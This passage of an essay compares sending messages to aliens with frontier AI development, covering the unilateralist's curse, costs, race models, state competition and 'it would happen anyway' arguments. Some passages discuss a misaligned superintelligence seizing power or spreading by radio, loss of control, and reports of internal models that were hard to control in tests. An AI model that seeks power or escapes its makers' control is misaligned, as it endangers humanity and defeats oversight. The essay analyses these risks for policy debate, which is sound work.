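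Some valuable acts also depend on one person acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before deliveries. It argues that society already punishes dissenters heavily, so another norm of deference would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. They reply that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority, but that such respect is weaker in science today.

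These examples are poor guides to a risk of extinction. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would only have wasted some time washing their hands. Nobody would be left to record a lone act that wiped out humanity, so the good results of past defiance are weak evidence about this kind of gamble. The essay accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but says that their dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. METI's practitioners, however, are mostly altruists, and nobody understands its danger well.

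### What it costs to send a message

The curse gets worse as more people can afford to act, and sending a message from an existing transmitter costs very little. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, John Billingham and James Benford analyse Cosmic Call 1, which Zaitsev sent from the 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in 1999 with a transmitter of up to 150 kilowatts. Four hours at that power is 600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $50 at the average US industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that the research group Epoch AI uses in its cost estimates. A transmitter draws more power than it radiates, but the electricity would still cost little. Most of the price of hiring a transmitter is what the owner charges for the dish and its staff.

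Getting permission to use a powerful transmitter is harder. The journalist Keith Cooper wrote on Centauri Dreams in 2017 that lack of access was effectively holding METI back, since few such transmitters existed apart from Arecibo and military radars. Arecibo has since collapsed. The owners of the remaining dishes could refuse to send messages, but they would also have to watch their own users. One of Cooper's readers imagined a researcher who books time to study an asteroid and instead sends the contents of an iPod to the stars.

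Cheap messages may also be too faint to hear. The power that reaches each square metre at a distance R is

S = W / (4πR²),

where W is the effective power of the transmission, which takes into account how tightly the dish focuses the beam. To reach ten times as far, a sender needs a hundred times the effective power. Billingham and Benford calculated how far away a listener could detect Cosmic Call 1 at its slower data rate. They considered a dish like the one at Evpatoria and an instrument on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope that was then still being planned.

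| Receiver | Range for reading the message | Range for noticing its energy over four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dish like Evpatoria's | 3 light years | 108 light years |
| Square Kilometre Array | 19 light years | 648 light years |

The target stars were between 32 and 70 light years away, too far for either receiver to read the message. Both could detect a burst of energy if they pointed at Earth for long enough, though their operators might not recognise it as a message. For critics who fear attracting attention, the range at which the energy can be detected matters more than the range at which the message can be read, because a listener could wonder who sent a signal without understanding it.

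These figures are also based on receivers like ours, but a civilization that could harm us from another star could presumably build a larger telescope. It might also detect the message to GJ 273b, which Benford calculated would be inaudible there. Faintness makes the messages sent so far less dangerous, but not necessarily harmless.

A sender who wants to be heard much farther away has to build a beacon. Billingham and Benford estimate that one with a range of 1,000 light years would cost $6.8 billion if it transmits continuously and $1.2 billion if it sends short pulses, which need much cheaper equipment for the same peak power. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (2008) considers beacons with effective powers of 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ watts for communication across the galaxy. These would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as Cosmic Call 1, which had an effective power of about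 10¹² watts.

METI is therefore cheap only when the signal is faint, and the number of actors who can impose the risk depends on how strong a signal must be to be dangerous. Anyone with access to a large dish can send a faint message, but only governments and very rich people or organisations could build a powerful beacon, and most of them have shown no interest.

### What it costs to build a frontier system

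The price of a frontier AI system depends on how much of the work one counts. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. According to a chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 run in 2023. That is less than the estimated cost of a pulsed beacon.

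Such figures are uncertain. A tenfold rise in a little over three years means costs roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5 times a year, even though Poleg's chart uses Epoch AI's data.

The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. A developer must first pay for many experiments to work out what to train, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that such experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The developer then needs more computers to serve its customers. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026)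 reported that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030.

Very few organisations can pay this much. Epoch AI identified five developers at the frontier of computing capacity in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. It measured their capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million, and SpaceXAI, which had the least capacity of the five, about 600,000.

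A newcomer would not need to have the money already. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), outside investors lent nearly all of the $50 billion. They lent most of it because Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic installs more of their chips, promised to cover part of any losses. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Sites with large power connections and permits are scarcer, and another company with powerful backers could compete for them.

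### Where a government could step in

High costs make frontier AI easier to restrain than METI because the work depends on a few suppliers and on buildings that anyone can see. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a government could enforce a limit through those companies as well as through the AI developers. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI tracks the construction of the largest American ones using satellite images and permits.

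A message gives far less warning. A transmission can last a few hours, looks like any other use of the dish, and can't be recalled once sent. Cooper complained on Centauri Dreams that the people behind the GJ 273b message had kept it secret for a month.

But satellite images can't show what the computers inside a building are doing. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop a particular kind of training would need inspectors or records from the operators.

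The unilateralist's curse remains even when there are few actors. In the worked example, five well-meaning people were still more likely than not to produce a harmful act. The main advantage of having only five developers is that their leaders could all meet to negotiate a limit, and a government could check whether they kept to it.

### Cheaper training and open-weight models

This advantage may not last. Each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance every year, according to Epoch AI. If this continued, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $68 million in five years, even without better training methods. The most advanced systems have still become more expensive to train because their developers use about five times as much computing power each year. A few companies could therefore remain the only ones able to build the most advanced systems, while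 many more become able to build what those companies have now.

Epoch AI has projected that by 2030 developers will have trained more than 200 models using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the number of actors able to create that danger will grow every year, and high costs will only delay them. If the danger comes only from the most advanced systems at any given time, the group that governments need to restrain could stay small.

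Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models without paying to train their own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these models with the best proprietary models available to the public. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

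The lag may be longer for some dangerous abilities. A British government institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at the upper end of that range. All these comparisons use models that the public can already buy or download. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lag is probably longer.

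Even so, a lag of months is shorter than the time governments usually need to write a law or negotiate a treaty. If a new system could help attack power grids, people all over the world might be able to download something similar within months. Semafor notes that users can also remove an open model's guardrails. The number of people able to misuse such a capability would rise from a handful to perhaps millions. The unilateralist's curse would then apply fully to AI, except that some of these people would not mean well.

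Open-weight models do much less to increase the number of people who can build the first superintelligence. Anyone who downloads a model gets capabilities that the leading developers have already surpassed, and advancing the frontier still takes enormous computing power. A follower might save money by learning from the leaders' results and running fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the financial accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fitted the pattern but Z.ai's did not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

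The developers of leading open-weight models need large data centres too, so a government can restrain them through the same suppliers until they publish. After that, the government can do very little, because copies spread quickly and nobody can recall them all. Publishing weights is closer to METI than training is, because one organisation can do it in an afternoon at almost no extra cost and can't undo it, just as Zaitsev couldn't take back a radio signal.

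### A warning to aliens about AI

In November 2025, James Miller and Alexey Turchin, who posts as avturchin, proposed warning aliens about dangerous AI. They fear that a hostile superintelligence would spread from Earth by radio, sending instructions that would recreate it wherever somebody followed them. The warning would advise aliens not to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI was in charge here.

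The message is also meant to influence the AI. A misaligned system deciding whether to seize power would have less to gain if distant civilizations were already on guard, so it would have less reason to risk failure. The senders would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which might give the AI a reason to spare humanity. Miller and Turchin admit that the plan has drawbacks. If humanity later built a safe AI, aliens might distrust everything it sent them, and campaigning for such a strange idea could embarrass people who work on AI safety.

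Proponents say the project would need no new infrastructure, since the sender could use existing transmitters, such as NASA's Deep Space Network, during quiet periods. This would make it one of the cheapest proposals for reducing the danger from AI. The first commenter asked how much energy it would take to send an obvious signal in every direction, given the background noise. Other critics replied that the distances made success extremely unlikely and that the money could save lives on Earth.

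Calculations of signal strength support the critics. Miller and Turchin suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, partly because an AI would have to wait so long to learn whether anyone there had heard. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, nearly 4,000 times the greatest range calculated for Cosmic Call 1. The same receiver could detect a signal from that distance only if it were sent with about 15 million times the effective power. No existing transmitter is nearly that powerful, so the plan depends on aliens having receivers vastly larger than the Square Kilometre Array.

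A defender of the plan answered that the main audience is the AI on Earth. On this view, the sender is like someone who shouts out of a window that there is an intruder in the room. The police may not be outside, but the intruder can't be sure. But a superintelligence could work out how strong the signal was. It would also know that aliens might be watching Earth whether or not anyone sent a warning, so the message may add little to its doubts.

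The plan closely fits the situation that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Its supporters want to protect everyone, other people think it is useless or harmful, and one person with access to a transmitter could send the message despite the disagreement. Sending it would also expose people to one risk without their consent to protect them from another. Miller and Turchin published their reasoning and let others criticise it before anyone transmitted, which is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But an operator of a large dish who found the proposal convincing could still ignore the criticism.

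## Commercial stakes and competition

Miller and Turchin would earn nothing from their warning to aliens, and hardly anyone has made money from sending messages to the stars. Companies that build frontier AI, however, are competing for some of the largest investments ever made. An AI company could therefore judge a risk correctly and take it anyway because a rival is close behind, whereas a METI group that endangers the world will probably do so because it misjudged the risk.

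### Who gains from a message

METI International, a nonprofit that relies on gifts, uses its online appeal *Hello, Universe* to ask donors to pay for radio and laser signals to nearby stars. Artists have sent messages too. In 2009, the artist Joe Davis sent the gene for a plant enzyme from Arecibo in a work called RuBisCo Stars, which Nautilus' *The best way yet to talk to aliens* lists among past transmissions.

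A few messages have been commercial. Science News' *Confirmed* reported that in 2008 a European scientific association used its transmitters in the Arctic to beam a Doritos advertisement at 47 Ursae Majoris, a star system about 40 light years away. According to Universe Today, the snack's manufacturer paid an undisclosed sum for the transmission and ran a contest in which the British public made the advertisement. The company wanted publicity on Earth, which it could get whether or not anyone received the message.

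Lone Signal tried to make METI a business in 2013. It took a 30-year lease on a dish in California and aimed it at Gliese 526, a star 17.6 light years away. Scientific American's *New Project Will Send Your Messages to Potential Exoplanets* reported that the first text message was free. After that, a text used one credit and a photograph used three, and four credits cost $0.99. "We do need to make a profit," said Jamie King, the chief executive. The company hoped to earn $100 million for a worldwide network of dishes, which would have taken about 400 million paid texts. It ran out of money and stopped transmitting after roughly two months.

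METI has commercial motives, since a sender who is paid has a reason to keep transmitting despite criticism. But these motives are weak. Lone Signal stopped transmitting because it lacked customers, before any government took an interest.

### The money behind frontier AI

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The previous record for an IPO was the roughly $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The money Anthropic raised would pay for more than 60 of the pulsed interstellar beacons that Billingham and Benford priced at $1.2 billion each.

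The companies that own most of the data centres are spending far more. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would probably invest over $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the total for five technology giants at up to $828 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, added up longer-term commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to spend on data centres, leases and energy. These totals overlap, and some of the spending will serve customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

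Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders plan to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The remaining 20% would be worth $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. A new charitable fund, pledges from staff and matching donations by the company could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. The founders' pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of their actions, but they are still under pressure to keep the company valuable, because the charities would also lose money if the share price fell.

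### Error and rivalry

The unilateralist's curse, which arises from honest mistakes rather than rivalry, fits METI fairly well. If one group makes contact, others can presumably learn from the reply, so a rival group loses little except the glory of being first.

AI companies have much more to lose from coming second. Each might speed up even if it would prefer that all of them slow down, because it can't count on the others to do so. Public statements suggest that some of their leaders would prefer a collective slowdown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment quoted an essay in which Amodei said that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Both companies are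 still building more capable systems.

The remedies therefore differ. Learning that a message is more dangerous than it seemed is reason enough for a METI sender to stop, but an AI executive who learns the same about a new system may also need some assurance that competitors will stop.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

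A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

Take five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, none of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all five choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.20. Now suppose that one team lowers its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 25%, and since 90% of its wins would succeed, its expected payoff rises to 0.225. The other four have the same incentive, so safety falls until a further cut would no longer pay. In general, a tiny cut raises a team's expected payoff by se/µ for each unit of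 safety it gives up, and costs it 1/n, its chance of having won anyway. Setting the two equal gives

s = µ/(en) = 2/(1 × 5) = 0.4,

so the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, less than half of what it would have had if everyone had been careful. All five would gain from an agreement that they could enforce, but a team that became careful on its own would only make itself more likely to lose.

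With two teams, a team that makes the same cut in safety, to 0.9, raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But its expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, because it was already likely enough to win that the added risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of extra speed. Both teams therefore choose complete safety. Adding rivals makes the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

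Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, and when they know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

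Information about capability adds danger because some teams learn from it that they need to gamble. When each of two bitter rivals knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A strong team at 1.8 chooses 0.9, while a weak one at 0.5 chooses 0.25 because it can hardly hope to win any other way. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level by the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then draw level only by abandoning all precautions. A leader that is more than 1 ahead can choose complete safety, so the danger lies in close races.

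However, extra competitors can reduce the risk if skill matters more and teams know only their own capabilities, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams cannot leave the race, negotiate or face a regulator, and precautions always slow them down. In the real industry, some safety work improves the product, and a company in second place can still earn a great deal. Being able to profit from second place resembles low enmity, and the table shows that halving e helps a lot. The model does explain how sensible people who understand the danger could cause a disaster, and how each of them could regret the competition while taking part in it.

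Enmity is close to zero in METI, and when enmity is zero (e = 0), every team in the model chooses complete safety, however many teams there are. Adding message senders still makes it more likely that one of them is overoptimistic, but it doesn't push the others to take risks.

### What rivals should know about each other

Sharing information is the simplest remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but in the race model it increases the risk. The results are compatible because the shared information is different. People under the curse disagree about whether an act is harmful, so pooling their evidence brings the optimists closer to the truth. The racing teams already agree on how much risk each level of safety carries. They learn who is ahead, which gives some of them a reason to take fewer precautions.

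It would follow that AI companies should tell each other what they know about dangers and keep quiet about their progress. In practice the two are hard to separate. A company that reports that its new system can break into power grids warns others of a danger, but also tells its competitors what they have to match. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also interfere with the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

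AI companies today know a good deal about each other's released systems, because anyone can test them, but less about unreleased ones. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal systems far more powerful than those they sell, so each can only estimate the other's lead. In the model, that uncertainty would usually be somewhat safer than full knowledge, though full knowledge can be safer when enmity is weak and µ is small. Real companies might respond to uncertainty by assuming the worst about a competitor, which the model doesn't allow for.

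### A race between states

Governments may race as well, and some people argue that the United States should. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. If he is right, the first state to build it could dictate terms to the others, which might never recover. A democracy would then have a strong reason to prevent an authoritarian state from building it first, and a comfortable lead might give the democracy time to work on safety. Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

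Katzke and Futerman accept this case's assumptions, that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it, but argue that these make a race self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival that expected America to dominate it permanently might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Better security could stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but that would give China more reason to use force.

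Even if the project survived, a system able to overpower every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other states to catch up, and such growth would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge could still use it to overpower their opponents at home, and the United States might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

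For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back provided that the other does too. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, which is the reading of their table that fits this definition. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever

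10p > 1 + p, that is, p > 1/9.

A government would only need to be just over 11% confident in its rival, so even very imperfect inspections could keep the peace.

This depends heavily on how leaders see the danger. A government that felt sure of controlling superintelligence might value winning alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then race even if it were certain its rival would not, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The argument works on leaders who already fear superintelligence, but leaders who don't fear it are the most likely to start a race.

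Leaders might race to build superintelligence even if they fear it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. A state concerned above all with its own survival would build superintelligence despite the 10% risk.

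The rest of the world would see this choice differently. If China were equally likely to lose control, American restraint would leave a 2% chance of that catastrophe (10% of 20%). Going ahead would make it five times as likely for everyone, including people the US government has no mandate to decide for.

Katzke and Futerman propose that states reduce such fears by verifying each other's restraint. In the example, the United States would prefer to hold back once it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Such a project needs very large data centres, which are visible from outside, and inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers could supply further evidence. They think a general AI treaty would probably fail because armies and businesses use the same systems, so they favour one limited to superintelligence. They accept that cheaper training, or training spread over many sites, would make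 cheating harder to detect, and that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

### Whether money can also restrain AI companies

Commercial interests make a halt harder to achieve. A company that has signed leases and energy contracts must pay for them even if its computers stand idle, and its shareholders will expect it to resist any law that would shut those computers down. It can also spend far more on lobbying and election campaigns than any METI group could. ABC News carried a report that Musk, whose businesses include the frontier developer SpaceXAI, had spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections. The sum shows how much an AI owner can afford to spend on politics, but not that he was trying to influence AI policy.

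But money also gives other people ways to restrain a company. Customers can leave after a failure, and courts can award damages that a rich company can pay. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A regulator can threaten to take away something valuable. The same threats would have little effect on a METI group, which has almost no revenue to lose.

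These checks work best against harms that customers and investors notice. Airlines take care partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Much of the harm from a misaligned AI would fall on people who never bought anything from its developer, and no court could award damages after human extinction. Investors react to AI news, but often for reasons unrelated to these harms. In October 2026, worries about cash flow and the cost of data centres helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, by $1 trillion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Three weeks later, other investors bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts, despite what ABC News called growing public unease about AI's risks.

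Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that commercial pressure favours caution. On November 24, five days after Anthropic's offering, Mills published an account based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to the account, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood what a release could mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

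The sources were anonymous, and a fear of what executives may do is not evidence that they have done it. Still, employees who own shares would lose money if their company stopped releasing models, which gives them a reason to play down such worries, so their accounts deserve more weight than the same complaint from a competitor.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model while it improved security. Delays cost money, so this is some evidence that the company doesn't base every decision on profit, but the delay was voluntary and the company could decide differently next time.

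Employees at both companies have also debated keeping the most powerful models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping it internal would also weaken the commercial checks, because customers can't abandon a product they have never been offered. Courts and investors would find it harder to learn that anything had gone wrong. The company could still use the model to speed up its own research and pull further ahead of its rivals.

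## The argument that holding back would change nothing

An AI developer that fears its rivals can defend its work by arguing that if it stopped, the others would carry on and the danger would be the same. METI's defenders similarly argue that aliens can already detect Earth, so a message adds no risk. Philosophers use the term causal impotence for this kind of claim, that one actor's restraint would make no difference to the outcome. If the claim is true, acting without a mandate looks less serious because nobody ends up worse off.

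### Whether aliens can already detect us

Writers call the METI version the barn door argument, after the saying about shutting the door once the horse has bolted. Television, radio and radar signals have leaked into space for decades, and nobody can call them back. "We've already blown our cover," Vakoch told Mounk. He argued that any civilization a couple of hundred years ahead of ours already knows we are here, and that a message tells it only that we want to make contact.

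At the 2015 press conference, Shostak estimated that receivers like ours at a distance of 100 light years would need to be roughly 100 to 1 million times more sensitive to pick up our leakage, The Space Review reported. But our receivers become about 100 times more sensitive every century, so at that rate a civilization would close the gap in one to three centuries. Listeners 1,000 light years away would receive a signal 100 times fainter, which adds another century. These are short times for a civilization that may be millions of years older than ours. A message also travels no faster than a television broadcast, so it can't overtake the leakage that left before it.

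Brin replied that the leakage is far too weak for any advanced civilization to detect across interstellar distances. He wrote in 2019 that Shostak admitted nobody could decipher the earlier leakage from more than half a light year away, even with a telescope 100 times as sensitive as our best. The two men are partly discussing different things, since deciphering a broadcast takes a much stronger signal than noticing it. Still, Shostak has to assume that receivers keep improving at the same rate for centuries and that somebody points them at Earth.

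Vakoch conceded to Mounk that a powerful message could reveal us for the first time to a civilization a thousand light years away. He said that such distant stars interest him less, because a reply would take 2,000 years. But a radio beam continues past its target, and other senders may choose to target distant stars.

Even if Vakoch is right about detection, a message could still make a difference. METI is meant to prompt a reply from civilizations that would otherwise stay silent, so its supporters must believe that a message can change what aliens do. If a message can change their behaviour, it might do so for the worse.

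### Three kinds of causal impotence

The philosopher Chelsea Haramia critiqued the barn door argument in 2024. As she reconstructs it, the argument is that Earth already sends detectable signals, so there is no point in stopping deliberate ones, and that an activity is permissible if there is no point in stopping it. Haramia tests three possible meanings of "no point", using a framework that Benjamin Hale developed for environmental ethics.

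One defense of messaging, called causal inefficacy, is that a message has some effect, but too little to matter among all our other signals. On this view, anyone who objects to messages but not to television is inconsistent. Haramia replies that a message may be much easier to notice than the rest. Broadcasts spread in all directions and fade quickly. The light that could reveal life on Earth has to compete with the Sun's glare and pass through gas and dust. Some radars are as powerful as a METI transmission, but their operators aim at missiles and asteroids, while METI senders aim at planets where somebody might live. This reply is weakest for radar, because radars have run for far longer than all the messages put together and their beams have had many more chances to reach someone by accident.

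A small effect can still matter morally, as Jonathan Glover argued in a 1975 paper on acts that seem to make no difference. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. Tiny probabilities matter in the same way. A message that raised the chance of human extinction by one in a billion would still mean eight expected deaths.

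Another answer is causal overdetermination, where the act would be enough to cause the outcome but the outcome will happen anyway. If everyone in a firing squad has live ammunition and good aim, one soldier who refuses to shoot can't save the prisoner. Glover's beans example doesn't apply here, because the soldier's refusal removes no part of the harm. Haramia objects that the barn door argument works only if Earth would certainly be detected without METI, and nobody can be certain of that without knowing anything about the listeners. A message might be the first or only signal they notice.

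Haramia thinks causal indeterminacy is the answer that fits METI. Whether anyone detects us, and what they do next, depends on many decisions here and elsewhere, and each party may act on guesses about the others. Nobody can trace how a message leads to its result until the result arrives, and the message may turn out to have been decisive or to have made no difference.

The mere possibility that a message will change nothing does not excuse the sender. Haramia compares the sender to someone who, just after a terrorist attack, posts a guess about the culprit's identity on social media. The post may go unread, or it may spread and ruin an innocent person's life. It is reckless either way, because its author knew that it might have a serious effect and had no good grounds for the accusation.

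### Whether Haramia's reply proves too much

If a possible effect is enough to make someone responsible, television stations and radar operators seem to be responsible too. *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, presented in Cowing (2020), places interstellar messages on a continuum with Earth's other signals and argues that the case against METI leads to absurd policies. Haramia answers that broadcasters have not tried to contact aliens or represent humanity, and that most have had no idea that aliens might hear them.

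Her appeal to awareness works for past signals, but a radar operator who has read about the METI dispute can't plead ignorance. The difference in purpose is a more convincing argument. Radar has to emit signals to help protect aircraft and track asteroids, whereas a METI sender adds a signal whose only purpose is to be noticed.

Haramia's argument from indeterminacy removes the excuse that holding back would change nothing, but it doesn't show that METI is wrong. Whether sending a message is wrong still depends on how likely the harm is and what the message might achieve.

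### "Someone else will build it"

AI companies predict that somebody else will build a superintelligence if they don't. They cannot claim that the harm has already happened, because nobody has built one yet. In May 2015, three months after Musk signed the METI statement, Altman wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

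Amodei (2026) gave a similar reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, writing that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He repeated the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise would make little sense if he thought stopping could never change anything.

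The barn door argument is a claim about physics and past emissions. Its truth does not depend on what METI groups do next, because going quiet now will not recall a broadcast from 1960. The AI companies' argument is a prediction about people who watch what the company does, hire its former staff and compete for its customers, so acting on it can help make it true. Altman wanted to act because Google would, and every company that joins the race gives the others the same reason to stay in it.

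The open-weight models that developers have already published are something like an open barn door for AI. Nobody can recall them, so a company that withholds a model no more capable than those prevents little misuse. This reasoning does not apply to more capable systems that nobody has built yet.

### The three readings applied to AI

"It would happen anyway" is a poor excuse for a frontier developer, because only a handful of companies are at the frontier and each makes up a large part of the effort. One engineer among thousands could use the excuse more plausibly, but the engineers build the system together, much as the bandits together empty the bowls.

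Overdetermination is closer to what the companies mean, and it is more plausible for AI than for METI. We don't know whether any aliens are listening, but we know that several well-funded rivals are trying to build the same kind of system. Still, if the leading company held back, a rival a few months behind would finish a few months later, and that time could be useful. It is also odd for five companies to offer the same excuse. Each may be right that the other four would carry on, but the five together can't say that anyone else is forcing the outcome, and if they know this, they have a reason to negotiate.

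The companies often add that whoever replaced them would be worse. This implies that it matters a great deal who builds AI, so they are no longer arguing that holding back would change nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research further.

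George can at least keep the keener chemist out, because there is only one job. A careful AI company doesn't take its rival's place by joining the race. Suppose that its system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's system 10%, that the rival will certainly build, and that the two risks are independent. If the careful company stays out, the total risk is 10%. If it joins, the total is

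1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%.

Joining makes the world safer only if it also cuts the rival's risk roughly in half, to below about 5.3%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the defence works only if the company's presence makes other companies much safer or prevents them from building at all.

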